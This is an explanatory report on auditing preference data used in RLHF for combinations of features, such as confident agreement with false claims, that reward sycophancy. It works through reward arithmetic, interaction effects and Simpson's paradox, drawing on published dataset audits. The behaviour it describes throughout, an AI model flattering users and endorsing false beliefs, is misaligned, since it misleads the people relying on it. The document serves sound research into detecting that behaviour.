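# Testing preference data for combinations of features that reward sycophancy

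## What preference data records and what an audit looks for

Preference data records judgments about which of two AI responses to the same prompt is better. Developers use it late in training to move a language model (a program that predicts text) towards the kinds of answer people choose. If people tend to pick the response that tells them they are right, a model trained on their choices may learn to agree with users who are wrong, a fault researchers call sycophancy. An audit checks the judgments for such tendencies, if possible before a model has learned from them.

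### From one comparison to a trained assistant

Preference data consists of preference pairs, each containing a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks the preferred one. Suppose a user wants to open her school report with the fact that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and asks for help with the wording. One response calls this a great fact and supplies a sentence. The other says that the Wall is probably too narrow to see from so far away, and suggests a different opening. A labeller picks the first. The dataset records this choice, but usually not the reason for it. The labeller may have liked the agreement, the certainty or the ready-made sentence, or may have believed the claim. Auditors work with thousands of pairs because a single pair cannot show which of these explanations is right.

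Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe the creation of a preference dataset as three draws: a prompt, then two candidate responses, then a label. Each draw limits what an auditor can learn. If both responses in every pair agreed with the user, an auditor could not tell whether labelers prefer agreement, however many labels there were. Movva and colleagues therefore separate measurable preferences, the ways the two responses differ, from expressed preferences, the differences that predict the label.

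Preference labels can come from human annotators, expert raters, AI feedback or automatic task verifiers, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning. Human judges also do different tasks in different datasets. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts HH-RLHF with Chatbot Arena. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful response as if they had written the request. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote on answers that usually come from two different models.

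*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the fairly standard pipeline that uses these pairs. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preference data and fit a reward model to it, and finally optimize the language model against the reward model. A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer on top. It takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the reward, which has to capture everything the labellers cared about.

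The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that is much older than language models. Write r(x, A) for the reward of response A to prompt x. The probability that a judge prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward difference. When the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 0.6, it is 1/(1 + e^(−0.6)), or about 65%. Rewards of 2.0 and 1.4 give the same result as rewards of 7.0 and 6.4, because the probability depends only on the difference. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which *From Approximation to Emergence* describes as logistic regression on reward differences.

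Inverting the formula turns a win rate p into a reward difference, which is the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)). For a 65% win rate, this is about 0.6. Auditors tend to work in log-odds because effects add up on that scale, whereas the same effect changes a win rate less when it is near 0% or 100%. Adding 0.6 raises a 50% win rate to 65%, but raises a 90% win rate only to about 94%.

In the last step the assistant generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the known solution to an idealized version of this step:

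$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here π_base(y | x) is the probability that the model gave response y to prompt x before this stage, π_β is the probability afterwards, and β is the strength of the optimization. Take two responses that the model originally produced equally often, with rewards 0.6 apart. After training, the odds in favour of the higher-scoring one are e^(0.6β) to 1, or about 1.8 to 1 when β is 1 and about 20 to 1 when β is 5. So a 65–35 split among labellers can turn into near-uniform behaviour in the assistant, which is why an auditor should worry about modest preferences. Real training only approximates this formula, and Shapira and colleagues point out that the shift is small when the starting model already behaves one way almost all the time.

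Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the pairs, using what Lambert calls direct-alignment algorithms. The pairs are the same, so the reasons for auditing them still apply.

### Who runs an audit, and when

The natural time to audit preference data is after it has been labelled and before preference fine-tuning, the training stage that uses it. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) ask whether developers can inspect a dataset at that point and decide which behaviours a model should be allowed to learn from it. To test whether inspection can predict what a model learns, they compared the chosen and rejected responses in Dolci, an open preference dataset, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on it and measured how its answers changed. Predictions organized by response feature across the whole dataset closely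 matched the measured changes (an R² of 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Predictions about particular kinds of prompt were less accurate (0.58), which Bhalla and colleagues attribute to rarity, since each such group of prompts often makes up only about 0.1% of the data. The prompt-specific analysis did identify some changes, including increased sycophancy on physics questions.

Measurable preferences depend only on the responses, so a developer can check them before paying for labels.

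Preference data is audited mostly by researchers at AI companies and universities. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran an early audit at Anthropic on part of HH-RLHF, after the company had already used some of that data to train the reward model behind its assistant Claude 2. Movva and colleagues, most of them at Berkeley, examined seven public datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta recommend auditing and rebalancing preference data before post-training begins.

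Researchers disagree about how much of the problem an audit of preference data can catch. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports sycophancy tests on open models at successive training checkpoints. Most of the sycophancy was present by the end of pre-training and supervised fine-tuning (the stage in which a model imitates example answers), and preference training often changed it little or not at all. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that sycophancy was present before post-training in most of the model lineages measured, and that later stages either increased or decreased it. Shapira and colleagues, however, found a higher rate of sycophancy in a model after reinforcement learning than in its counterpart from the supervised stage.

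An assistant trained on clean preference data may still fail to correct its users. But a small change in a benchmark average can accompany a large change on one kind of prompt, which is roughly what Bhalla and colleagues saw with physics. Even if preference training did not cause the failure, the preference pairs determine whether this stage reduces it.

### Features, effects and interactions

A feature is a describable property of a response, such as agreeing with the user, sounding confident, being long or being polite. Auditors use features because nobody can tell what a reward model prefers by reading its parameters. They label each response for the features they care about and check which features correlate with being chosen. Movva and colleagues note that a model can still learn a feature that correlates with the choice but didn't cause it. For example, if the confident responses in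 a dataset are also better informed, the labellers may have rewarded knowledge while the model learns to favour confidence.

Agreement and confidence are enough to define the terms. Let A be 1 for a response that agrees with the user and 0 for one that does not, and let C be 1 for a confident response and 0 for a hesitant one. Suppose that the part of the reward that depends on these two features is

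$$r = aA + cC + dAC$$

The last term, the product, counts only when a response is both agreeing and confident.

A conditional effect is how much one feature changes preference while another stays at a stated value. If agreement changes the reward by a among hesitant responses and by a + d among confident ones, the interaction is the difference, d. Agreement also changes the effect of confidence by d. If d is zero, each feature has the same effect regardless of the other's value.

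The average effect of a feature is its effect averaged over the other features as they occur in the data. Suppose agreement has an effect of a in responses that aren't confident and a + d in responses that are. If a share p of the responses are confident, the average effect of agreement is a + dp. The average therefore depends on both the labellers' taste and the make-up of the dataset. Unless d is zero, the same labellers would produce a different average if they were shown more confident responses.

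A combination is two or more features in the same response, here agreement and confidence, and it can raise the reward without any interaction between them. If agreement adds 0.3 to the reward and confidence adds 0.3, then with no interaction, confident agreement beats hesitant disagreement about 65% of the time. An auditor who measured each feature separately could have predicted this, but would miss combinations where the interaction term d is not zero.

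### When agreement is a fault

Agreeing with a user is often appropriate, as when the user says that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, in which a response endorses what users claim, want or think of themselves when a good answer would have corrected them, added a caveat or maintained its position. Shapira and colleagues define it more narrowly, as agreement with a false belief. The broader definition also covers, for example, unearned praise for a poem and one-sided support in a quarrel between friends.

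On either definition, whether agreement is sycophantic depends on whether the user's claim is correct, false, contested or impossible to check. This property, called claim validity, belongs to the prompt. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) therefore treats sycophancy as a relation between the content of the prompt and the content of the response. Shapira and colleagues write it as the product of a score for how far the response endorses the user's stance and an indicator that equals 1 when the stance is false and 0 otherwise.

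Sharma and colleagues found that, other features being equal, responses were more likely to be preferred if they matched the user's beliefs, and also if they were truthful. The first result is evidence of a preference for agreement, but it is evidence of a preference for sycophancy only if it holds when the user's beliefs are wrong. Bhalla and colleagues raise a similar concern about refusals. A dataset-wide test may show that chosen responses are more often refusals, which is good if the prompts were dangerous but bad if they were harmless requests for advice.

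Claim validity also behaves differently from a response feature in the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so anything that depends only on the prompt adds the same amount to both rewards and drops out of the difference. A false claim can therefore influence which response wins only by changing how much agreement, confidence or some other response feature affects the reward. An auditor has to look for these interactions rather than for an effect of validity on its own.

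Sycophancy therefore involves two properties, agreement in the response and a claim in the prompt that does not deserve it. Confident agreement with a false claim involves three. In the formula above, a and d may differ between prompts with false claims and prompts with correct ones. A developer who wants an honest assistant would want agreement with a false claim to lower the reward at either level of confidence, so a and a + d should both be negative for those prompts. Averaged over all prompts, a and a + d could look harmless, because in most datasets many users are right.

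### Two meanings of "not preferred alone"

People often describe a hidden combination by saying that labellers do not prefer agreement alone but do prefer agreement together with confidence. This can mean two things, which lead to different predictions.

It can mean that agreement makes no difference when confidence is absent. Then a is zero, and the average effect of agreement is dp. If d is positive, this effect is small when confident responses are rare, but it is not zero. For example, if d is 0.6 and one response in ten is confident, the average effect is 0.06, which gives an agreeing response a win rate of about 51.5% against an otherwise similar one. A large enough audit of agreement alone would detect this effect, though an auditor might well dismiss it as trivial.

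It can also mean that agreement has no average effect in the data. Then a + dp is zero, so if d is positive, a must be negative, which means the labellers marked hesitant agreement down by just enough to offset what they gave to confident agreement. An audit that tests only agreement will miss this no matter how large it is, because the average effect is zero. The effects cancel only for that dataset's mix of confident and hesitant responses. If labellers also reward confidence, training will make the assistant more confident, so p will rise in its own answers and the average effect of agreement will rise above zero.

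## Why checking one feature at a time can miss a combination

Suppose labellers mark down hesitant agreement and confidence without agreement, but reward confident agreement. An auditor who tested agreement and confidence separately could do both tests correctly, find no overall preference for either, and pass a dataset in which confident agreement wins two out of three comparisons.

### A worked example

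Imagine a dataset in which 25% of responses agree with the user and 25% sound confident. The two features occur independently, so agreeing responses are confident as often as any others. This gives four kinds of response:

| Response | Share of responses | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 56.25% | 0 |
| Agreement only | 18.75% | −0.3 |
| Confidence only | 18.75% | −0.3 |
| Both | 6.25% | +0.6 |

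An auditor who wants to know about agreement takes the pairs in which one response agrees and the other does not, and counts how often the agreeing one wins. If the dataset pairs responses at random, these comparisons come in four types, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns each reward difference into a win rate:

| Agreeing response | Other response | Share of comparisons | Reward difference | Agreeing response wins |
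|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | Hesitant | 56.25% | −0.3 | 42.6% |
| Hesitant | Confident | 18.75% | 0 | 50.0% |
| Confident | Hesitant | 18.75% | +0.6 | 64.6% |
| Confident | Confident | 6.25% | +0.9 | 71.1% |

These win rates average 49.9% when weighted by how common each kind of comparison is. The agreeing response wins less than half the time when both responses are hesitant, which is the case in more than half of the comparisons. Its higher win rate in the rarer comparisons where it is also confident offsets this. The shares and rewards stay the same if the two features are swapped, so the audit of confidence also gives 49.9%, and both features pass.

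The cancellation is exact on the reward scale. Agreeing responses have a mean reward of 0.75 × (−0.3) + 0.25 × 0.6 = −0.075, and the others have a mean reward of 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × (−0.3) = −0.075. The missing 0.1 of a percentage point comes from the logistic function, which flattens as reward differences grow. A difference of 0.9 therefore moves the win rate by slightly less than three times as much as a difference of 0.3.

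A larger sample would not fix this audit. Among 15,000 random pairs, about 5,600 compare an agreeing response with one that does not agree, so the win rate has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Reliably distinguishing a 49.9% win rate from 50% would take roughly a million such comparisons, and the auditor would then conclude that labellers very slightly dislike agreement.

Confident agreement beats a response with neither feature 64.6% of the time, and beats a randomly chosen response of any other kind about 67% of the time. It makes up only 6.25% of responses, but 15,000 pairs would include about 1,760 that compare it with another kind of response, enough to measure the 67% to within about two percentage points. The auditor can therefore detect the combination in the existing data by sorting responses by both features at once.

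### The average depends on the mix of responses

In the formula r = aA + cC + dAC, the example has a = c = −0.3, and the interaction d is 0.6 − (−0.3) − (−0.3) = 1.2. The average effect of agreement is a + dp, where p is the share of confident responses. The same rule comes out of subtracting the mean reward of the other responses from that of the agreeing ones:

$$\big[(1-p)\,a + p\,(a + c + d)\big] - pc = a + dp$$

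The effect of confidence, c, cancels because both groups are confident equally often. With the numbers above, the average is −0.3 + 1.2 × 0.25 = 0.

Suppose the developer collects a second dataset from the same labellers but uses a more assertive model to write the responses, so that 60% of them are confident. The average effect of agreement becomes −0.3 + 1.2 × 0.6 = +0.42, and agreeing responses win about 60% of the time. If a very cautious model wrote the responses and only 10% were confident, the average effect would be −0.18 and agreeing responses would win about 45% of the time. An auditor might then report that labellers resist flattery. The labellers' preferences are the same in all three datasets, so a clean audit of one dataset is weak evidence that the next will be clean, even if the same people label both.

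Auditing confidence does not detect the change. Confidence's average effect depends on the share of responses that agree, which remains 25%, so confidence still passes in the dataset where agreement fails.

The same feature can have opposite effects in different real datasets. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes raised a response's predicted win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Informality was strongly preferred on Chatbot Arena, but in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics, it had the largest negative effect of the features they compared. Differences in labellers and prompts probably explain much of this. But the rule shows that a feature's average effect can change sign even when the labellers and prompts are the same, because the responses differ in some other respect.

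An exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence, but a test can miss the combination without one. With 15,000 pairs, a test at the usual 5% level detects no bias if the win rate is within about 1.3 points of 50%. In the example, this happens whenever between about 21% and 30% of responses are confident. Outside that range, an auditor is more likely to underestimate the bias. If 35% of responses are confident, agreement wins about 53% of comparisons, which an auditor might record as a minor bias, although confident agreement still beats a response with neither feature 64.6% of the time.

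The rule also assumes that the two features are independent, and in real responses they may not be. If a share p₁ of agreeing responses and a share p₀ of the others are confident, the difference in mean reward is

$$a + c\,(p_1 - p_0) + d\,p_1$$

Suppose 40% of agreeing responses are confident and 20% of the others are. Overall, 25% of responses are still confident, but the difference is now −0.3 − 0.06 + 0.48 = +0.12, and agreeing responses win about 53% of the time. The middle term is ordinary confounding, where the effect of confidence is attributed to agreement because agreeing responses are more often confident. The last term is the interaction, which needs different treatment.

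### Adjusting for other features

Auditors usually deal with confounding by putting all the features into one regression, which estimates the effect of each with the others held constant. This accounts for the middle term, but it misses the interaction if the regression is additive, meaning that each feature gets a single coefficient and the model adds them up. In the worked example, agreement lowers the reward by 0.3 in hesitant responses and raises it by 0.9 in confident ones, and a single coefficient can't represent both effects. An additive regression would give agreement and confidence coefficients of almost zero, so it would predict a win rate of about 50% for confident agreement against a response with neither feature. The true rate is 64.6%. To correct this error, the auditor would need to add a product term for the two features, because more data alone would only make the wrong estimate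 more precise.

Sharma and colleagues used an additive regression in their 2023 audit of HH-RLHF. They gave GPT-4 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of the dataset and asked which response had more of each of 23 features (which was more polite, for example, or more truthful), with the option of calling the two equal. They coded the answers as +1, −1 or 0 and modelled the labellers' choices as

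$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here φᵢ is the code for feature i, αᵢ is the effect of that feature and σ is the logistic function. The Bayesian regression assumed at the start that each effect was probably near zero and as likely to be negative as positive.

The model predicted the labellers' choice on 71.3% of held-out pairs. A single feature changed the probability of being chosen by up to about six percentage points. Sharma and colleagues refitted the model without a sixth of the data, and again with individual features removed. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but authoritativeness was more predictive in some of these refits. GPT-4's instructions described authoritativeness as a confident, commanding or forceful style.

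The model included both agreement and authoritativeness, which is very close to confidence, and both mattered. But when a response agrees more and is more authoritative than its rival, the model can only add the two effects. It adds the effect of truthfulness in the same way, so a response that endorses a false belief gains for agreeing and loses for being untrue. Labellers might stop checking the facts once a response has told them they are right, but this regression would not show it.

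The team also couldn't have fixed this afterwards by adding a product term, because the comparative labels discard information that the term needs. When one response is more confident, the pair gets the same codes, 0 for agreement and +1 for confidence, whether both responses agree with the user or neither does. In the worked example, the more confident response wins 71.1% of the time when both agree and 42.6% when neither does, but someone who has only the codes can't tell these cases apart.

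Missing combinations may have mattered little for HH-RLHF. Sharma and colleagues point out that their model's accuracy is comparable to the roughly 72% of a 52-billion-parameter preference model (another name for a reward model) trained on the same data. A model of that size could have learned combinations, so if it was hardly more accurate, there may have been few to learn.

This is some evidence against large interactions that affect many pairs, but weak evidence about rare ones. The 71.3% comes from about 1,000 pairs and has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Suppose that labellers reward confident agreement as in the worked example, but only when the user's claim is false, and that one prompt in ten contains a false claim. About 1.2% of pairs would then compare confident agreement with a false claim to some other response. A model that always picked the confident agreement in those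 pairs would be right about 67% of the time, which would raise overall accuracy by only about 0.2 points compared with guessing. GPT-4 may also have recognized true and false statements better than the preference model did, which would hide some of the accuracy lost by using an additive formula.

### Testing each feature separately

Some audits do not adjust for other features at all. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, study requests for personal advice, where there is often no fact to be wrong about. They define social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. Their evaluation framework, ELEPHANT, uses GPT-4o to judge whether a response shows behaviours such as these:

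- emotional validation, which means reassuring the user without criticism
- indirect language, such as hedged suggestions
- indirect action, or advice on coping that leaves the user's situation as it is
- accepting the user's framing of the problem without question

To find out whether preference data rewards these behaviours, they compared the preferred and rejected responses to 1,404 advice queries from three datasets (946 from PRISM, 359 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 99 from UltraFeedback), using a separate t-test for each behaviour. Preferred responses contained significantly more emotional validation and indirect language. There was no significant difference in indirect action or in accepting the user's framing.

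A test of a single behaviour compares how common it is among preferred and rejected responses. In the worked example, about 25% of the responses in each group agree with the user, but 8.3% of the preferred responses agree confidently, compared with 4.2% of the rejected ones. So if a test finds no effect for accepting the user's framing, labellers may not care about it, or they may like it when it comes with reassurance and dislike it otherwise.

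ELEPHANT's labels could help to settle this because they record whether each response shows a behaviour, rather than which of two responses shows more of it. The sample is also big enough to detect an effect like the one in the example. If each query supplied one pair, the gap between 8.3% and 4.2% would be more than four standard errors.

The positive result for validation also depends on what else the responses contained. On a different set of advice questions, Cheng and colleagues found that eight language models accepted the user's framing in 90% of their answers, on average. If the responses in the preference datasets were similar, then p for accepted framing is about 0.9, and the average effect of validation is a + 0.9d, which is close to its effect in responses that accept the framing. We would learn very little from the test about responses that validate the user but question their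 framing.

Movva and colleagues set out to avoid choosing features in advance. They convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that re-expresses data in terms of a few recurring components, then learns 32 features of these differences, of which about four are active in a typical pair. A language model describes each feature in words, and the researchers keep only descriptions that agree with the feature's values on fresh pairs. Finally, they fit a separate logistic regression for each feature:

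$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell)$$

The value of feature j is z_j, its effect is β_j, and ℓ is the difference in word count between the two responses. The regression therefore adjusts for length but not for the other 31 features.

This method found preferences that few people would have thought to test. Refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 points on Chatbot Arena. On Community Alignment, a dataset in which one model writes responses that deliberately reflect different values, mentioning sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points, apparently because it was usually irrelevant to the question. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting, instead of answering directly, lowered the win rate by 14 points in HH-RLHF. Giving a definitive answer raised it by 8 points on Reddit, but giving definitive opinions lowered it by 8 in PRISM.

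Each of these numbers is an average effect, so the rule applies to all of them. However, a learned feature can itself be a combination. For example, one feature from Community Alignment, which gained 12 points, combines optimistic framing with omitting critique. The autoencoder might also learn confident agreement as a single feature, in which case a single-feature test would catch it. This depends partly on how many features the autoencoder is allowed to learn. With 128 instead of 32, it found 72 distinct features on Community Alignment rather than 24, though a larger proportion of the total were redundant.

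Sycophancy about facts poses a more basic difficulty, because the data offer few opportunities to observe agreement with a plainly false claim. This is because Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics questions, where correctness might dominate the labels and text embeddings probably do not capture it.

The version of the paper published at the ICLR conference in 2026 includes some analyses of interactions. In the first, Movva and colleagues predicted labels from response embeddings, with and without terms for the interaction between prompt and response. They measured success by AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The interaction terms raised the average only from 0.717 to 0.726, but the gain in HH-RLHF was larger, from 0.647 to 0.674. This suggests that, at least in HH-RLHF, labellers judge the same kind of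 response differently depending on the prompt.

They also let the effect of a feature vary between annotators. On Community Alignment, annotators generally preferred lists to prose, but an estimated 18% preferred prose. Another check came closer to testing two response features together. On Chatbot Arena, responses that avoided sexual content tended to lose. To check whether labellers were just punishing refusals, the researchers removed all pairs with an explicit refusal. The conditional effect, measured only where neither response explicitly refused, was the same as before. But none of these analyses multiplies one response feature by another, so the paper does not show whether any two features have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects.

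Movva and colleagues' results give a different impression of HH-RLHF than Sharma and colleagues' accuracy does. On that dataset, a regression on the 32 learned features reached an AUC of 0.587, compared with 0.789 for a fine-tuned reward model, so the regression achieved only 30% of the reward model's improvement over chance. Movva and colleagues suggest that part of the gap comes from information that features of the response alone do not capture, such as whether an answer is correct for its prompt. Combinations of features could account for some of the rest, but the gap alone is not enough to determine how much.

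### The same problem in fairness auditing

Researchers who audit algorithms for discrimination have studied a problem with the same structure. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population split evenly by race (black and white) and by gender (male and female), with race and gender independent. A classifier accepts every black man and white woman and rejects every black woman and white man. It accepts half of each race and half of each gender, so it passes a check on race and a check on gender.

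The rule for average effects gives the same answer. Being black raises the acceptance rate by 100 percentage points among men and lowers it by 100 points among women, so the interaction is −200 points. Half the population are women, so the average effect of being black is 100 − 200 × 0.5 = 0.

Kearns and colleagues report that standard machine learning methods produced similar violations on real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that in later experiments, common techniques such as reweighting the data often satisfied fairness constraints for single groups but left substantial violations where groups overlap. The same is probably true of preference data. A developer who rebalanced the worked example so that agreement, and then confidence, was equally common among preferred and rejected responses would change almost nothing.

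Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical, because an auditor can combine d attributes to define 2^d groups. Kearns and colleagues show that the data needed to estimate all the group averages grows only in proportion to d, so the harder part is searching through the groups. They prove that auditing a rich class of subgroups is computationally equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which is roughly the task of finding a rule that predicts labels better than chance, even if no rule fits them perfectly. This is intractable in the worst case, even for simple combinations, but ordinary learning methods often work well enough in practice. Kearns and colleagues used fast regression algorithms to search for unfairly treated groups in a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes.

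Their proofs concern classifiers rather than preference pairs, but the same arithmetic applies. The 23 features in Sharma and colleagues' audit form 253 pairs of features, which a computer can check quickly. They also form more than eight million subsets, and testing each of those makes much less sense. Kearns and colleagues also warn against requiring fairness for every conceivable group, since any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassifies. Likewise, once responses have been labeled, an auditor can always define a set of responses that happened to win. The auditor therefore has to limit which combinations to test, or some will look rewarded only by chance.

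## How differences between prompts hide or reverse an effect

Labellers may reject agreement on one kind of prompt and reward it on another, so averaging over prompts can hide a preference just as averaging over response features can. Some comparisons even show the opposite of the effect that holds on every kind of prompt.

### Three patterns that share a name

People use the name Simpson's paradox for at least three patterns, which cause different errors. We can see them by sorting the prompts into two strata, by whether the user's claim is true or false, and then looking at the pairs in which exactly one response agrees with the user.

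The effect of agreement may differ in size between true and false claims. If agreement wins 55% of comparisons on false claims and 75% on true ones, and there are equally many comparisons of each kind, the pooled win rate is 65%. This correctly shows that labellers favour agreement, but it greatly exaggerates how much they favour agreement with false claims.

Opposite effects may also cancel. If agreement wins 35% of comparisons on false claims and 65% on true ones, with equal numbers of each, the pooled win rate is 50% and an audit finds no preference. These labellers are doing roughly what a developer would want. The pooled rate would also be 50% if the two rates were swapped, but the labellers would then be rewarding sycophancy and penalizing warranted agreement.

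In a true reversal, the effect has the same direction in every stratum but the opposite direction in the pooled data. Statisticians usually reserve the term "Simpson's paradox" for this pattern.

The win rate in these examples can't truly reverse. If a share w of the pairs concern false claims, the pooled win rate is

$$W = w\,W_{\text{false}} + (1-w)\,W_{\text{true}}$$

This is a weighted average, so it always lies between the two win rates it combines. If agreement wins more than half of the comparisons in every stratum, it wins more than half overall, however many strata there are. The auditor may still badly misjudge the size of the effect or miss it altogether.

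Comparing two sets of pairs is riskier. An auditor might compute one win rate for confident agreement and another for hedged agreement to see which wins more often. Each win rate is a weighted average across strata. If the weights differ between the two sets, the difference between the win rates may not resemble the difference within any stratum.

### A worked reversal

Suppose every pair sets a response that agrees with the user against one that corrects the user. In 1,000 pairs the agreeing response is confident, and in another 1,000 it is hedged. The agreeing response wins this often:

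| Agreeing response | False claims | True claims | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 320 of 800 (40%) | 170 of 200 (85%) | 490 of 1,000 (49%) |
| Hedged | 60 of 200 (30%) | 640 of 800 (80%) | 700 of 1,000 (70%) |

Confidence helps agreement by 10 percentage points on false claims and by 5 points on true ones, but in the pooled data it appears to hurt agreement by 21 points.

This happens because 80% of the confident pairs concern false claims, where agreement usually loses, compared with 20% of the hedged pairs. If both sets had contained equal numbers of true and false claims, confident agreement would have won 62.5% of the time and hedged agreement 55%, a difference of +7.5 points. But agreement wins about 35% of the time on false claims and 82.5% on true ones, a drop of 47.5 points, and the share of false claims is 60 percentage points higher in the confident set. The unequal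 mix therefore subtracts 0.6 × 47.5 = 28.5 points, which changes the difference to 7.5 − 28.5 = −21 points.

A much smaller imbalance would also reverse the comparison. If 20% of the hedged pairs concern false claims, it is enough for more than a third of the confident pairs to concern them. This could happen if people who hold false beliefs tend to state them firmly and the model that writes the responses tends to match the user's tone. Confident agreement would then be more common on false claims.

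Of the 700 wins for hedged agreement, 640 came from agreeing with true claims. On false claims, labellers usually chose the correction, but they did so less reliably when the agreement was confident than when it was hedged. An auditor who saw only the pooled rates would probably conclude instead that labellers distrust confident agreement and prefer hedged agreement.

The mix of prompts can cause this reversal only because claim validity changes the effect of agreement.

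### Agreement in three preference datasets

Bhattacharjee and colleagues sorted real preference pairs by the validity of the user's claim. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment and kept those where the user made at least one claim. This left 18,060 pairs from HH-RLHF, 12,759 from Chatbot Arena and 10,964 four-way choices from Community Alignment, which they expanded into 32,891 pairs.

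A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, graded the responses in two steps. First it recorded the validity of each claim, how open the user seemed to disagreement, and the stakes (the harm a wrong reaction could do). It could label a claim valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, or unverifiable. The last label was for personal experiences, such as a quarrel with a boss. The model then gave the response an agreeability score from 0, for a strong challenge, to 6, for explicit validation. Responses that failed to challenge a claim that needed correction were also flagged for inappropriate agreement.

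On 299 responses that three of the researchers labelled by hand, the grader matched the majority verdict on inappropriate agreement 92% of the time. In all 24 disagreements, it flagged a response that the majority had passed, so it flags responses somewhat too often. The default grader, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed less with one another. On 14,201 pairs from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, any two of them gave the same answer only 54% to 61% of the time when judging which response was more validating, or whether the two were equal.

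The scale also mixes agreement with firmness. Explicit validation scores higher than implicit validation, which is often hedged. A preference for high-scoring responses might therefore be a preference for agreement, for confident agreement, or for both.

The main measure, the gap, is the share of pairs in which the preferred response is more agreeable minus the share in which it is less agreeable. The last column shows the win rate, which is the first share recalculated without ties.

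| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap (points) | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

HH-RLHF has a larger gap than Chatbot Arena only because it has fewer ties. Under the two other graders, the gaps for these datasets ranged from about 7 to 10 points, and with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the grader, the gap was larger in Chatbot Arena. The gap for Community Alignment was between 1.5 and 3.4 points. The results from all three graders therefore support the conclusion that labellers preferred agreeable responses on average, but not a ranking of HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena by gap size.

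The gap varies a great deal by kind of prompt. These are some of the slices that Bhattacharjee and colleagues report, in percentage points:

| Kind of claim or user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
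| Unverifiable, about the user's actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Valid, user closed to disagreement | +19.3 | +21.8 | +8.6 |
| Valid, user open to disagreement | +13.9 | +13.4 | +3.2 |
| Invalid, user open to disagreement | +6.7 | −3.5 | +4.1 |
| Unverifiable, user closed to disagreement | +5.6 | +17.2 | −1.4 |

In HH-RLHF, every gap in the table is positive, so the effect varies in size but not direction. The aggregate gap of +10.6 overstates how much labellers rewarded agreement with invalid moral claims, where the gap was +3.4.

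Chatbot Arena shows mostly the same pattern, but the error is more worrying because the aggregate of +8.6 greatly understates the preference for validating invalid moral claims. That gap was +23.4, the largest in the table. When users with an invalid claim seemed open to disagreement, the gap was −3.5. People who make invalid moral claims may often be defensive about them, in which case openness would explain part of the difference. The two slices overlap, and the published figures don't separate them.

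Opposing effects come closest to cancelling out in Community Alignment. Labellers rewarded agreement with valid claims and mostly penalized agreement with unverifiable claims, contested claims about AI and invalid moral claims, so the aggregate effect is small. Among its American annotators, the gap was +10.1 for invalid factual claims but −14.2 for contested claims that users made about themselves. The near-zero aggregate therefore doesn't show that these annotators were indifferent to agreement, or that they reliably resisted it when it was wrong.

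Some of the small negative gaps may be noise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report slices with more than 100 pairs. If half of the pairs are ties, the gap in a slice of 100 has a standard error of about 7 points. A gap of +23.4 would stand out even in a slice of that size, but gaps of −2.3 and −3.5 would not. Each choice in Community Alignment also produces three pairs, so these pairs carry less information than the same number of independent pairs. The re-grading by other models covered the aggregate gaps but not the slices.

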